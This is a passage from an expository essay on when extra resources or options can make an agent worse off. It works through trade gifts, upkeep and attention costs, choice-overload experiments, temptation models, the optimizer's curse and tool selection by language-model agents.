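| Score without a gift | 33⅓ | 50 | 16⅔ |
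| Score after a gift of 20 apples | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Before the gift, a unit of butter costs 2 apples. The donor then gives the recipient 20 apples. At the old price, the donor can afford 6⅔ fewer units of butter and the recipient only 5 more, so some butter goes unsold and its price falls. This hurts the recipient, whose income comes from selling butter. The third country gains from cheaper butter, but it wants 4 apples with every unit, so its demand for butter rises only a little. The price keeps falling until a unit of butter costs 1 apple. By then the recipient has lost more on its butter than it gained from the gift.

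The recipient would have been better off refusing. If it has already accepted, using free disposal makes it worse off. In the same model, a recipient that destroys the 20 apples on arrival scores about 8. Apples are scarcer, so the price of butter falls further, to about 0.18 apples. Hiding the gift from the market would lower the price just as much.

Alice gained by destroying her bread because she sold bread, and scarcity raised its price. The recipient would be destroying apples, which it needs to buy. It can throw the apples away for free, but to restore the situation before the gift it would have to send them back, because the donor no longer has them.

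The paradox depends on several special features. If buyers switched to butter when it became cheap, the price wouldn't fall so far. Kang and Rasmusen use fixed ratios to rule this out, which makes the example clearer and more extreme. With only two countries, the paradox requires more than one possible set of equilibrium prices. Kang and Rasmusen also cite a 1983 result by Jagdish Bhagwati, Richard Brecher and Tatsuo Hatta that the paradox doesn't occur if countries set the tariffs that serve them best. So a recipient with enough control over its own trade could avoid the harm.

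Giving goods away is rarely the most efficient way to change a price. In another of Kang and Rasmusen's examples, a country can lower the price of the butter it imports by giving away 11.75 apples, but destroying 3.7 would lower it by the same amount. The practical danger to recipients is therefore probably small. Still, the paradox shows that a gift can harm its recipient even when nobody means to take anything from them, which rules out one defence of the claim that more resources never hurt.

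### Resentment

In the market examples, other people respond only to prices, but people may also respond to someone having options they lack. Gallow suggests that an agent with a larger menu than other people may provoke resentment and competition that damage its relationships, and that it isn't irrational to count this damage as a disadvantage.

This case differs from the defender's bridge because the harm depends on a comparison with others. Suppose one employee gets permission to work from home. She may never use it, but her colleagues know that she could, and some of them stop covering for her when she is ill. If everybody had received the same permission, nobody would have minded. She might therefore be able to remove the harm by getting the others the same permission, without giving up her own.

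How much resentment matters depends on the agent's goals. Resentment from friends is a loss to somebody who values friendship for its own sake, even if the friends do nothing about it. An agent that cares only about paperclips is worse off only if people act on their resentment, for example by refusing to sell it wire.

Gallow does not estimate how large this disadvantage is or how often it arises. He only needs it to be possible, because he is arguing against the idea that having more options must be valuable. In a committee with a veto rule, even a small disadvantage of this kind may block an acquisition.

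### Who bears the effects in a committee

The site away from the wetland offers the archivist, the conservationist and the mathematician gains of 4, 0 and 6. Each of them could lose from something that happens just because the committee owns it:

| What happens | Who loses | Would concealing the site help? | Would discarding it at once help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival library sees the site and rushes to buy up old texts | Archivist | Yes, for as long as the secret lasts | Only if the library finds out before it has bought them |
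| A fence around the site keeps animals from reaching the wetland | Conservationist | No | Only if the fence comes down before they need to cross |
| Other institutes resent the committee and stop sharing their proofs | Mathematician | Yes, for as long as the secret lasts | Perhaps not, because resentment can outlast its cause |

Suppose the rival library's purchases leave the archivist worse off by 5. The net changes are then (−1, 0, 6), so the archivist vetoes the site, even though it was partly meant to benefit the archivist. Switching the servers off wouldn't help, because the library would still buy the texts and the changes would be (−5, 0, 0).

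A right to veto the use of cooling water later would have protected the conservationist from the other site. A later veto wouldn't help the archivist, because the library responds when the committee acquires this site, whether or not the committee uses it. The archivist therefore has to object before the acquisition. Afterward, the committee can still choose the default plan, but the plan no longer has the same outcome, so the unanimity result doesn't apply.

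Secrecy might lead the archivist to accept the site. If the library finds out with probability q, the archivist's expected change is 4 − 5q, so it accepts the site as long as q is below 0.8. But if the library would respond by building its own servers and cooling them with water from the wetland, the conservationist would lose 5 whenever the library found out. Its expected loss would be 5q, so it would veto the site if there were any chance of discovery.

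The rest of the committee could also conceal the site's effects from the conservationist. The conservationist might then vote for a fence that it would have vetoed if it had known about the animals. The vote would be unanimous only because the conservationist was wrong about what it was agreeing to. Secrecy among the subagents harms them, even though secrecy toward outsiders protects them.

The veto can also be an advantage against outsiders. Suppose the committee is the defender with the bridge, its default plan is to stand and fight, and one subagent would never consent to giving up the ground. The others would rather retreat than fight, but can't without its agreement. If the attacker knows this, he stays away, and the others get 5 instead of the 2 that a single agent with their preferences would get. Schelling similarly argued that a government may get better terms abroad if its legislature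 has forbidden it to make concessions. With the veto, the subagents can keep the bridge, but if the attacker doesn't know about the veto, he may attack, and those who wanted to retreat will have to fight even though the bridge is still there.

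## Upkeep and attention costs

A resource can make its owner worse off even if nobody else knows about it and it disturbs nothing around it. A man who keeps a sailing boat in a locked shed can't use the shed for anything else, and the hull rots unless he paints it. The space and paint are part of the boat's holding cost, which he bears even if he never sails.

Holding costs come mostly from storage, protection, repair and coordination. A library, for example, needs shelves, locks, a bookbinder and a catalogue, and the catalogue takes more work as the library grows. Resources also lose value with age.

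### Upkeep that the owner can skip

Depreciation alone can't leave an owner worse off than someone who never had the resource. If a woman inherits a car worth £5,000 and it is worthless ten years later, she has lost £5,000, but she has no less than she would have had without the car. Repairs can't make her worse off either if she is free to skip them. She can pay for new brakes when they are worth more to her than they cost, and otherwise leave the car unrepaired in the yard.

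Upkeep harms owners when they can't skip it. The owner of a horse has to feed it, and the Pennsylvania couple who couldn't abandon their vacant lot still owed the homeowners' association its fees. An owner who stops maintaining a dam may drown the people downstream. Leaving an unwanted resource idle doesn't help these owners, because they still have to pay for its upkeep.

Upkeep weakens the other half of the informal argument, that extra resources might help, even when the owner can avoid it. Suppose a set of snow chains costs £5 a year to store and saves its owner £60 in a year with heavy snow. The chains are worth keeping only if the chance of heavy snow is more than 1 in 12. If the chance is lower and he can throw them away for free, they haven't harmed him, but he has no reason to keep them.

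### The best size of a stock

Let G(x) be the gain from holding x units of a resource and H(x) the cost of holding them. The net value is

N(x) = G(x) − H(x)

If, beyond a certain size, every extra unit adds more to the holding cost than to the gain, the net value falls from there on. The best stock is then finite, and no larger than that size. A market gardener with greenhouses that she has to heat might face these figures:

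| Greenhouses | Gain | Upkeep | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | 30 | 35 | −5 |

The fourth greenhouse adds 4 to her gain and 5 to her upkeep, so she should refuse it even as a gift. She would be worse off with seven greenhouses than with none.

In this example the gain levels off while upkeep rises steadily. The best stock can also be finite when the gain never levels off, if upkeep rises at an increasing rate. The work of coordination often grows this way, because the number of pairs of people who may need to talk grows faster than the number of people. If each member of a team adds 10 and coordinating each pair subtracts 3, a team of four is best, with a net value of 40 − 18 = 22. A team of eight has 28 pairs and a net value of 80 − 84 = −4.

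Some resources have no best amount. Money in a bank account comes close, since a million pounds is no harder to store than a hundred. If each extra unit adds more gain than upkeep, the agent should keep collecting.

Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips kept acquiring the means to check its count, provided that doing so had no relevant cost. Upkeep could be such a cost, but only if it lowers the chance of having exactly 32 paperclips, since the agent wants nothing else. For example, the count might have a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and each scanner the agent adds might cut that chance by 90%. Each scanner might also have a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire and destroying a paperclip. The fifth scanner lowers the chance of a wrong count by 9 in a million, so it is worth the risk of fire. The sixth would lower it by only 0.9 in a million, so the agent stops at five.

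Even when upkeep makes the best stock finite, that stock can be enormous. If the gain from x units is the natural logarithm of x, and upkeep subtracts c per unit, the best stock is 1/c units. An upkeep of one trillionth per unit therefore gives a best stock of a trillion units. Upkeep means that more resources can hurt, but it is no reason to expect an agent to stop at a modest level.

### The same upkeep, different subagents

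Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence much less than it costs a human. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. His argument is about acquiring resources, but it also applies to upkeep. For example, a keen gardener doesn't think of an hour's weeding as a cost.

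The reply has limits, since upkeep also takes time, energy and materials that most agents could have used for something else. How much an agent loses depends on its goal, and subagents in a committee have different goals. The conservationist vetoed the site away from the wetland even when a guard there cost every subagent the same, because the conservationist gained nothing to offset its share of the cost.

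The subagents also disagree about how much to hold. Say that the committee can install servers in blocks. The first block brings the site's gains of 4, 0 and 6, each later block brings half the gains of the one before, and every block needs 3 in upkeep, again shared equally:

| Net change from adding a block | Archivist | Conservationist | Mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 2 |
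| Third | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

The mathematician wants three blocks, the archivist wants two but doesn't mind a third, and the conservationist wants none. If the committee votes on one block at a time, the stock grows only to the size preferred by the subagent who wants the fewest, which here is zero. It would grow further if the committee charged the upkeep to those who gain.

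The outcome also depends on whether the committee asks about each block separately or all four at once. The archivist and the mathematician would both vote against the fourth block by itself, but both would accept an all-or-nothing offer of four blocks, which would leave them 3.5 and 7.25 better off, respectively.

### The cost of looking

An attention cost is whatever an agent gives up by examining and comparing options before it chooses. Gallow counts this as a disadvantage of larger menus, and adds that it isn't irrational to want to choose from a curated list. To show that some agents have no reason to hoard resources, he imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The example also applies to menus, because each carton the agent stopped to compare would delay the delivery a little.

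We can work out when a longer menu does harm. Let each option have a value drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, which the chooser learns by inspecting it at a cost of 0.01. The best of n options has an average value of n/(n + 1), so somebody who inspects n options and takes the best gets on average

n/(n + 1) − 0.01n

| Options inspected | Average value of the best | Cost of inspecting | Net value |
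|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 48 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

A chooser who has to inspect every option is better off with 6 options than with 24. With 48, he would do about as well by picking one at random without inspecting any. With 99, the burden of inspecting them all cancels out everything he gains.

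If he can stop when he likes, he inspects nine options and gets 0.81, whether the menu has 24 options or 24,000. A tenth inspection would raise the average value of the best option he finds by 1/110, or about 0.009, which is less than he would lose by making it. His best stock of inspected options is therefore nine, just as the gardener's best stock of greenhouses was three.

He can do better still by deciding after each inspection whether to make another. Another inspection is worthwhile if it raises the best value so far by more than 0.01 on average. If that value is t, the average increase is (1 − t)²/2, which equals 0.01 when t is about 0.86. So he should take the first option worth more than 0.86, or the best of them all if none is. This gives him about 0.81 with 6 options and 0.86 with 24, so the longer menu helps him.

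Extra options can therefore hurt through attention costs only when the chooser can't decline to look at them. Sometimes a duty requires looking, as when a trustee has to consider every offer.

More often, the old options become hard to find among the new ones. Suppose a caretaker has one key on her ring, which opens the boiler room, and somebody adds nine keys that look the same but open other doors. She can still open the boiler room, but it now takes her 5.5 tries on average instead of one. If she had marked the original key with paint, the new ones would not have slowed her down. A curated list works the same way, because it lets people ignore the other options without first working out which ones to ignore.

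### Can thinking costs make a longer menu worse?

Economists have built several theories of choosers who find thinking costly, and the theories disagree about whether extra options can do harm.

The theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims set out in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), assumes that people can process only a limited amount of information and choose sensibly what to attend to. Sims measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty. Ellis's *Foundations for Optimal Inattention* models an agent who chooses both what to attend to and what to do, with the cost of attention subtracted from expected utility.

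Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied the idea to menus in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). In their model, an agent whose attention costs λ per unit of information chooses option i, when its value is vᵢ, with a probability proportional to

Pᵢ × e^(vᵢ/λ)

Here Pᵢ is how often the agent would choose option i on average, before learning anything about the present case. If two options look equally promising beforehand, but one is worth 1 and the other 0, an agent with a λ of 0.5 picks the better one 88 percent of the time. With a λ of 2, which makes attention cost four times as much, it picks the better one only 62 percent of the time.

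In this theory, adding an option can't lower the value of a menu, because the agent can set the new option's P to zero, ignore it and behave as before at the same cost.

A new option can still change how often the agent chooses the old ones, sometimes in a surprising direction. Suppose a traveller can take a bus, which is worth 5 to him, or go to the station for a train, which is worth 10 if it is running and 0 if it isn't. The train has a 40 percent chance of running, and finding out costs 3. Checking would give him 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 4 on average, which is less than 5, so he always takes the bus without checking.

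Now a coach company offers a service worth 9 that runs only when the train doesn't. Checking gives him 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 − 3 = 6.4, which is more than he can get without checking, so he checks, and he takes the train the 40 percent of the time it runs. The coach makes him better off by 1.4, but it also leads him to take the train, which he didn't do before. If he were made up of subagents, one that hated trains might have a reason to object to the coach.

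In *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, Ergin and Sarver (2010) study somebody who is unsure of her tastes and finds it tiring to work them out. A coin toss will decide whether she eats at a seafood restaurant, which serves tuna and salmon, or at a steak restaurant, which serves filet mignon and ribeye. She would rather see how the coin lands before she chooses a dish. Otherwise she would have to pick both a fish and a steak beforehand, and half of that thinking would be wasted.

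They prove that, given certain axioms about her preferences, she values a menu A as if by the formula

V(A) = max over G of [average value of the best choice from A given G − c(G)]

where G is a way of contemplating her tastes and c(G) is what it costs her. She picks whichever way of contemplating suits the menu best.

Ergin and Sarver argue that such a person wouldn't want a shorter menu to keep herself from overanalysing the decision, because she is free to ignore the extra dishes. Their formula supports this. If menu B contains everything in A, any given way of contemplating leads to a choice from B that is at least as good on average, and is equally unpleasant. V(B) therefore can't be lower than V(A). The same holds in a variant where contemplation isn't unpleasant but she can only do a limited amount of it. They note that regret or temptation could make her want a shorter menu, but they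 leave both out of the model.

Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, a working paper that came out in a journal in 2013, reaches the opposite answer. He imagines a customer choosing between three phone companies. Company A offers three calling plans, B offers those three and three more, and C offers B's six and 34 others. The customer may prefer B to A because it gives her more choice, and also prefer B to C because she dreads comparing 40 plans. His formula for the value of a menu is

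W(A) = average value of the best option in A − C(A)

C(A) is the thinking cost she expects from menu A. It is zero for a menu with one option and never negative. In this theory, adding options can lower a menu's value, because C may rise by more than the first term. But C doesn't have to rise. Ortoleva points out that adding another wine to a wine list makes choosing harder, while adding the option "get ten million dollars" makes it very easy.

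To apply the formula, he has to separate how much a person likes what is on a menu from how much she dislikes choosing from it. He does this with a coin toss like the one in the restaurant example. She chooses from both menus in advance, and the coin decides which choice she gets. Making the coin slightly more likely to give her the choice from the first menu doesn't change how much thinking she has to do. So if she welcomes the change, she must prefer what the first menu contains.

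In Ergin and Sarver's theory, the cost depends on the thinking a person decides to do, whereas in Ortoleva's it depends on the menu she faces. In the example with values between 0 and 1, Ortoleva's formula applies to a chooser who has to inspect all 24 options and gets 0.96 − 0.24 = 0.72. Ergin and Sarver's formula applies to a chooser who stops at nine and gets 0.81.

Ortoleva's phone example needs some reason why the customer can't go to company C and look only at B's six plans. He argues similarly against a rival explanation, that people like a short wine list because an expert has selected it. Someone who has already seen the expert's list, he says, can find the same wines on the longer one, so she has no reason to insist on the short list. The same seems true of the phone customer, unless C has scattered the six plans among the other 34 and she can't pick them out. If she can't, Ortoleva's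 formula describes her well, as it would the caretaker with ten keys.

### Jams, chocolates and lotteries

*When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, describes the best-known experiment on whether people ignore extra options. They set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store in California, sometimes with 6 exotic jams and sometimes with 24. Everybody who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of the same brand.

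Sixty percent of passing customers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40 percent at the smaller one. But only 4 of the 145 people who stopped at the table with 24 jams bought a jar (3 percent), compared with 31 of the 104 who stopped at the table with 6 (30 percent). The large table may have drawn in people with less interest in jam, but that can't account for the whole difference, since the small table also sold far more jam per passing customer.

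The effort of inspecting jams doesn't explain the result very well. Customers tasted only one or two jams at either table, so those at the large table were already ignoring most of its jams. It also isn't clear that the large table made anybody worse off, because a customer who goes home without jam may be happy.

Iyengar and Lepper's chocolate experiment comes closer to measuring harm. Participants who chose from 30 chocolates found the choice more enjoyable than those who chose from 6, but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, while the other group rated theirs 6.3. At the end, all participants could take either money or a box of chocolates as payment. Only 12 percent of those who had chosen from 30 took the box, compared with 48 percent of those who had chosen from 6.

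An experiment by Salgado (2006), which Ortoleva describes, tests the wish for a shorter menu more directly. Participants had to choose one of 50 lotteries. Before choosing, they could ask a computer to replace the 50 with 5 picked at random, which they couldn't see in advance, and 48 percent did so. When the initial menu had 25 lotteries, 32 percent did. The random selection carried no expert advice, and regret doesn't seem to explain the result either, since people behaved much the same whether or not they would learn which lottery had been best.

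A participant who wanted to look at only five lotteries could have looked at any five of the 50 and ignored the rest. In theory, the computer's offer was therefore worth nothing, and the 48 percent may include people who didn't care either way and said yes. But indifference alone wouldn't explain why fewer people accepted when the menu was shorter. Some of those who accepted probably doubted they could stop at five.

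### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the famous results. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket, with 504 participants, and found no harm from the larger display. Rainer Greifeneder found no difference between small and large selections of exotic chocolates, and a version with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the effect.

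Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, then pooled 63 results from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. They expressed each result as the difference between the small-menu and large-menu groups in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that the larger menu did harm. A typical experiment compared about 6 options with about 30. The average effect was practically zero, at 0.02 with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

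The individual results, however, varied more than chance would easily explain. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.35, so an average of zero is compatible with quite large benefits in some settings and quite large harms in others. But when Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results, most of the unexplained variation disappeared, while the average stayed near zero.

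Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from earlier research, with 7,202 participants. They found that large menus are more likely to do harm when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult (under time pressure, for example), people are unsure of their preferences, or they want to get the choice over with little effort. After accounting for these four factors, they found a significant overall effect of large menus, contrary to the earlier meta-analysis.

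The two findings are compatible, as an older experiment by Alexander Chernev shows. He asked some people to describe their ideal chocolate, then had everyone choose from either 4 or 16 chocolates. People offered the larger selection stood by their choice less firmly if they hadn't described an ideal (an effect of 0.72) and more firmly if they had (−0.36). The average of the two effects is 0.18, which doesn't describe either group.

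The average effect across a literature therefore depends on which situations researchers happened to study. If half of them had tested people who knew what they wanted and half people who didn't, large harms and large benefits could cancel out. An analysis that separates the situations would find both. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that expertise or clear prior preferences lowered the effect by 0.50, so the two teams agree that knowing what you want matters.

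The two meta-analyses disagree more about whether anyone can predict overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues identified conditions that seem necessary for it, such as unfamiliar options and no obvious favourite, but none that reliably produce it. Chernev and colleagues thought that their four factors had reliable effects. However, the earlier meta-analysis found that effects in journal articles were 0.27 higher than in unpublished work, which suggests that experiments showing harm were easier to publish, and the later one may have inherited this bias.

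According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Long, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied overload in the lists of products that online shops recommend. They warn retailers against simply recommending more products, although showing an extra one costs almost nothing, and advise them to test which number earns the most. Like the jam study, this concerns what is good for the seller, and a shopper who leaves without buying anything has lost very little.

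Even if extra options have no effect on average, the claim that they never hurt is false if they reliably hurt some people. Still, the experiments don't support the opposite claim that long menus are usually bad for people. They suggest that people are fairly good at ignoring extra options when they know what they are looking for, but bad at it otherwise.

### A subagent that would rather not look

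Under a veto rule, the subagent with the least to gain from a new plan may also have the least reason to study it. Suppose the site away from the wetland makes 20 new plans possible. None of them benefits the conservationist, and each has a 5 percent chance of harming the wetland, which would leave the conservationist 6 worse off. Studying a plan would show whether it is harmful, but would leave the conservationist 0.1 worse off.

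If the conservationist consents to a plan without studying it, it expects to lose 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. If it studies the plan first, it loses 0.1. If it refuses without looking, it loses nothing, so it refuses all 20 plans. It doesn't object to owning the site, since it can always withhold consent later, but the servers never run, and the archivist and the mathematician miss their gains of 4 and 6. Everyone is exactly as well off as before, although about 19 of the 20 plans were harmless.

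The committee might try to prevent this by requiring every subagent to study every plan. The conservationist would then be certain to incur a cost of 20 × 0.1 = 2, and would veto the site itself. The archivist and the mathematician would incur the same cost but still want the site, because their net gains would be 2 and 4.

The conservationist would change its mind and study the plan if a harmless plan brought it a small benefit. With a benefit of 0.2, studying the plan would be worth 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.09 on average.

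## Choosers that cannot ignore bad options

The last of the four conditions is that the agent can ignore bad options. Even when the other three hold, an agent can end up worse off by picking something it should have left alone. For example, a dieter whose sister gives him a box of chocolates can still eat an apple, but he may well eat the chocolates.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their agent as one that takes the best feasible plan, so it never has trouble ignoring bad options. Real choosers may give in to options they know are bad, mistake bad options for good ones, or choose partly at random.

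### Flexibility and temptation

Extra options are valuable to somebody who doesn't yet know what she will want. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. Suppose a woman packing for a train journey thinks she is equally likely to want a novel or crosswords. The book she turns out to want is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4. Packing either book alone is worth 7 on average, but packing both is worth 10.

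Kreps's formula for the value of a menu A is

V(A) = sum over moods s of π(s) × (max over x in A of uₛ(x))

where π(s) is the weight she gives to mood s and uₛ is her utility function in that mood. Adding an item to A can't lower any of the maxima, so it can't lower V. The economist Sadowski, who restates the formula, calls this property Monotonicity. It amounts to the set-inclusion proof applied once for each mood.

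Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a woman who knows what she wants but also knows that she will be tempted. In the morning she would like to have a vegetarian dish for lunch, but by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. Their formula is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how good she judges an option to be in the morning, and v is how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. She picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option on the menu minus the v of the option she picks.

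Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4:

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | Vegetarian dish | 10 |
| Both, with a mild craving (the hamburger's v is 3) | Vegetarian dish | 7 |
| Both, with a strong craving (the hamburger's v is 8) | Hamburger | 4 |
| Hamburger only | Hamburger | 4 |

If the craving is mild, she eats the vegetarian dish, as she would have at a vegetarian restaurant, but loses 3 to the effort of resisting the hamburger. If the craving is strong, she eats the hamburger and makes no effort to resist, but has the worse meal by her morning judgement. She gives in once the craving exceeds 6, which is how much she preferred the vegetarian dish that morning.

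With the mild craving, she may not seem to choose badly, since she picks the right meal. One could say instead that eating the vegetarian dish while craving a hamburger is a different outcome from eating it in peace. The larger menu then lacks one of the smaller menu's outcomes, so the inclusion step fails. The strong craving is a clearer failure of the choice step, because the vegetarian dish is available and she doesn't order it. In both cases she has good reason to book a table somewhere that doesn't serve hamburgers.

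Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the most tempting option on a menu matters. Under their formula, a combined menu is therefore never worse than the worse of its two parts, a property they call Set Betweenness. They acknowledge that temptation may sometimes build up, so that a trolley of ten cakes is harder to resist than any single cake. *Temptation–Driven Preferences* argues that Set Betweenness excludes plausible forms of temptation, and proposes other axioms. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) keeps Set Betweenness but lets the difficulty of self-control rise ever more steeply, so a cake that is twice as tempting can be more than twice as hard to resist.

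### Options that look better than they are

People without cravings can still choose badly from a long menu if they misjudge what is on it. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) describe analysts who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate. Similarly, the student with the top mark in a class was probably both good at the subject and lucky that day.

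In their simplest example, three alternatives are each worth exactly 0, and the error in each estimate is drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a chooser who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten alternatives, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

It is smaller when the alternatives really differ. If they are worth −1, 0 and 1, the chooser picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which the authors put right in a correction the following year.)

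Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. Let V be the estimates and μ the true values. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(i) − μ(i) ≥ V(i) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as i, and the second holds because i has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error in the estimate for b. That error is 0 on average, so the disappointment on the left is at least 0 on average.

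A chooser can be disappointed without being worse off. If she has three alternatives worth 0 each, she gets 0 whatever she picks, just as she would with only one. Extra options harm her when she picks one of them over something better.

Suppose she has an option that she knows is worth 1, and somebody adds n duds. Each dud is worth 0, but her estimate of it has a standard normal error. If she takes the estimates at face value, she picks a dud whenever at least one estimate is above 1. Each estimate has an 84 percent chance of being lower than that, so she gets 0.84ⁿ on average. The second column below shows how quickly this falls:

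| Number of duds | She takes estimates at face value | She halves each noisy estimate | She knows the duds are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 1 |

Smith and Winkler suggest treating the estimates as noisy and using Bayes' rule to combine them with what the chooser believed beforehand. If she knows for certain that the duds are worth 0, she ignores the estimates and always gets 1. If she believes that the true values of such options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as much as the errors do, she should halve each estimate. She then picks a dud only if its estimate is above 2. This helps a lot, but her average still falls as the menu grows, because she believes the duds' true values vary when they are all 0.

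If her belief is right, and some of the new options really are worth more than 1, she does better with a longer menu when she halves the estimates. One extra option raises her average from 1 to 1.03, and ten raise it to 1.21. If she took the same estimates at face value, one extra option would lower her average to 0.98, but ten would raise it to 1.13.

Discounting restores monotonicity because she leaves the sure option only for one worth more than 1 on average, given everything she knows. This is Good's theorem again, with the estimates as the free information. But she has to know how noisy the estimates are and how much the true values vary, and Ben-Haim asks where she would get those probabilities.

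Options sometimes come with misleading information about their own value. In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, a reader imagines ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first says 50 and is accurate. Somebody has altered each of the other nine labels by rolling two twenty-sided dice and adding the difference between them, so that they now say 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but all nine of these boxes contain 45 coins, five fewer than the first.

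A careful chooser could work out that the first box is probably the best. The nine labels average 48.6, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. The dice alone would produce about 8.2, so almost all the variation is probably noise. Shrinking the 60 towards the average to correct for this noise gives an estimate of about 49 coins, just below the 50 in the first box.

Another commenter points out that the correction usually doesn't change which option ranks highest. If all ten labels were equally noisy, and the chooser had no other reason to tell the boxes apart, shrinking the estimates would keep them in the same order. She would expect fewer coins but pick the same box. The correction affects her choice when some estimates are noisier than others, as they may well be when an agent compares a familiar plan with plans that a new resource has made possible.

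### Choosing partly at random

Some choosers are more likely to pick better options but don't always do so. A common way to model them is to make the probability of choosing each option proportional to e^(2 × utility). Suppose one option is worth 1 and k others are worth 0. The chooser then gets, on average,

e² / (e² + k)

The probability of choosing the good option is 0.88 with one dud, 0.42 with 10 and 0.07 with 100. The good option is always about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as any particular dud, but with 100 duds the chooser will very probably pick one of them instead.

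This chooser has some chance of picking any option on the menu, however bad, whereas Matějka and McKay's agent can rule out an option in advance.

Adding even a fairly good option can lower the chooser's average, because each new option pulls the average towards its own value. The average falls whenever the new option is worth less than the current average. If the menu has one option worth 1 and one worth 0, adding an option worth 0.8 lowers the average from 0.88 to 0.85.

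A more discriminating chooser can handle a much longer menu. If we replace the 2 in the formula with 6.6, the chooser gets 0.88 on average with 100 duds. Keeping that average requires adding another 4.6 each time the number of duds grows a hundredfold. So a chooser whose judgement improves steadily could handle menus that grow exponentially.

The result also depends on the chooser treating every dud as a separate option. Suppose the 100 duds are identical tins of stale biscuits. A chooser who first decides between fresh bread and stale biscuits, and then picks a tin, faces one dud and gets 0.88.

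Choices that look random don't always involve mistakes. The woman on the train may read the novel on half her journeys and do crosswords on the other half because her mood changes. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, work out when a person's choices between menus are consistent with her later choices from them, so that she correctly anticipates what she will pick. In that case, her behaviour varies but longer menus never hurt her. An observer who saw only which book she read couldn't tell whether she was following her mood or making mistakes. Seeing whether she prefers to pack both books or only one would tell the observer more.

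### Language models with more tools

Language-model agents are useful for testing this because an experimenter can add options without changing anything else. The model reads the user's request and a description of every available tool, such as a calendar or a weather service, and decides which tools to call. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines a tool's utility so that it can be zero or negative, in which case adding the tool leaves the agent's expected accuracy unchanged or lowers it.

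The tests in *Mem2ActBench* (2026) show that the kind of tool matters much more than the number, at least for short lists. Its authors gave an agent the right tool and up to four others. In one version they picked the others at random, and in another they picked those closest in meaning to the right tool. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the agent chose correctly:

| Tools available | Others picked at random | Others similar to the right tool |
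|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 95.5 | 78.0 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 69.75 |

The agent ignored unrelated tools almost perfectly, but similar ones made it about 25 percentage points less likely to choose the right tool. Both lists contain five descriptions, so having more to read can't easily explain the difference. The similar tools also made the agent worse at filling in the details of a request when it chose the right tool.

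Accuracy fell more slowly than the exponential formula predicts, probably because the experimenters added the most similar tool first, so the later ones were easier to rule out. If all four similar tools had been as confusing as the first, the formula would give an accuracy of about 50 percent with five tools.

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also names confusability as the main cause of errors when an agent chooses among many skills. It finds that an agent can handle only a limited number of skills before its choices get worse.

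In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) tested whether models choose the wrong tool because they fail to attend to the right one. Three small open models made 198 errors on 900 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Chen measured the models' attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the text affects processing. In 80 percent of the errors, the right tool's description received more attention than any other tool's, compared with 21 percent expected by chance.

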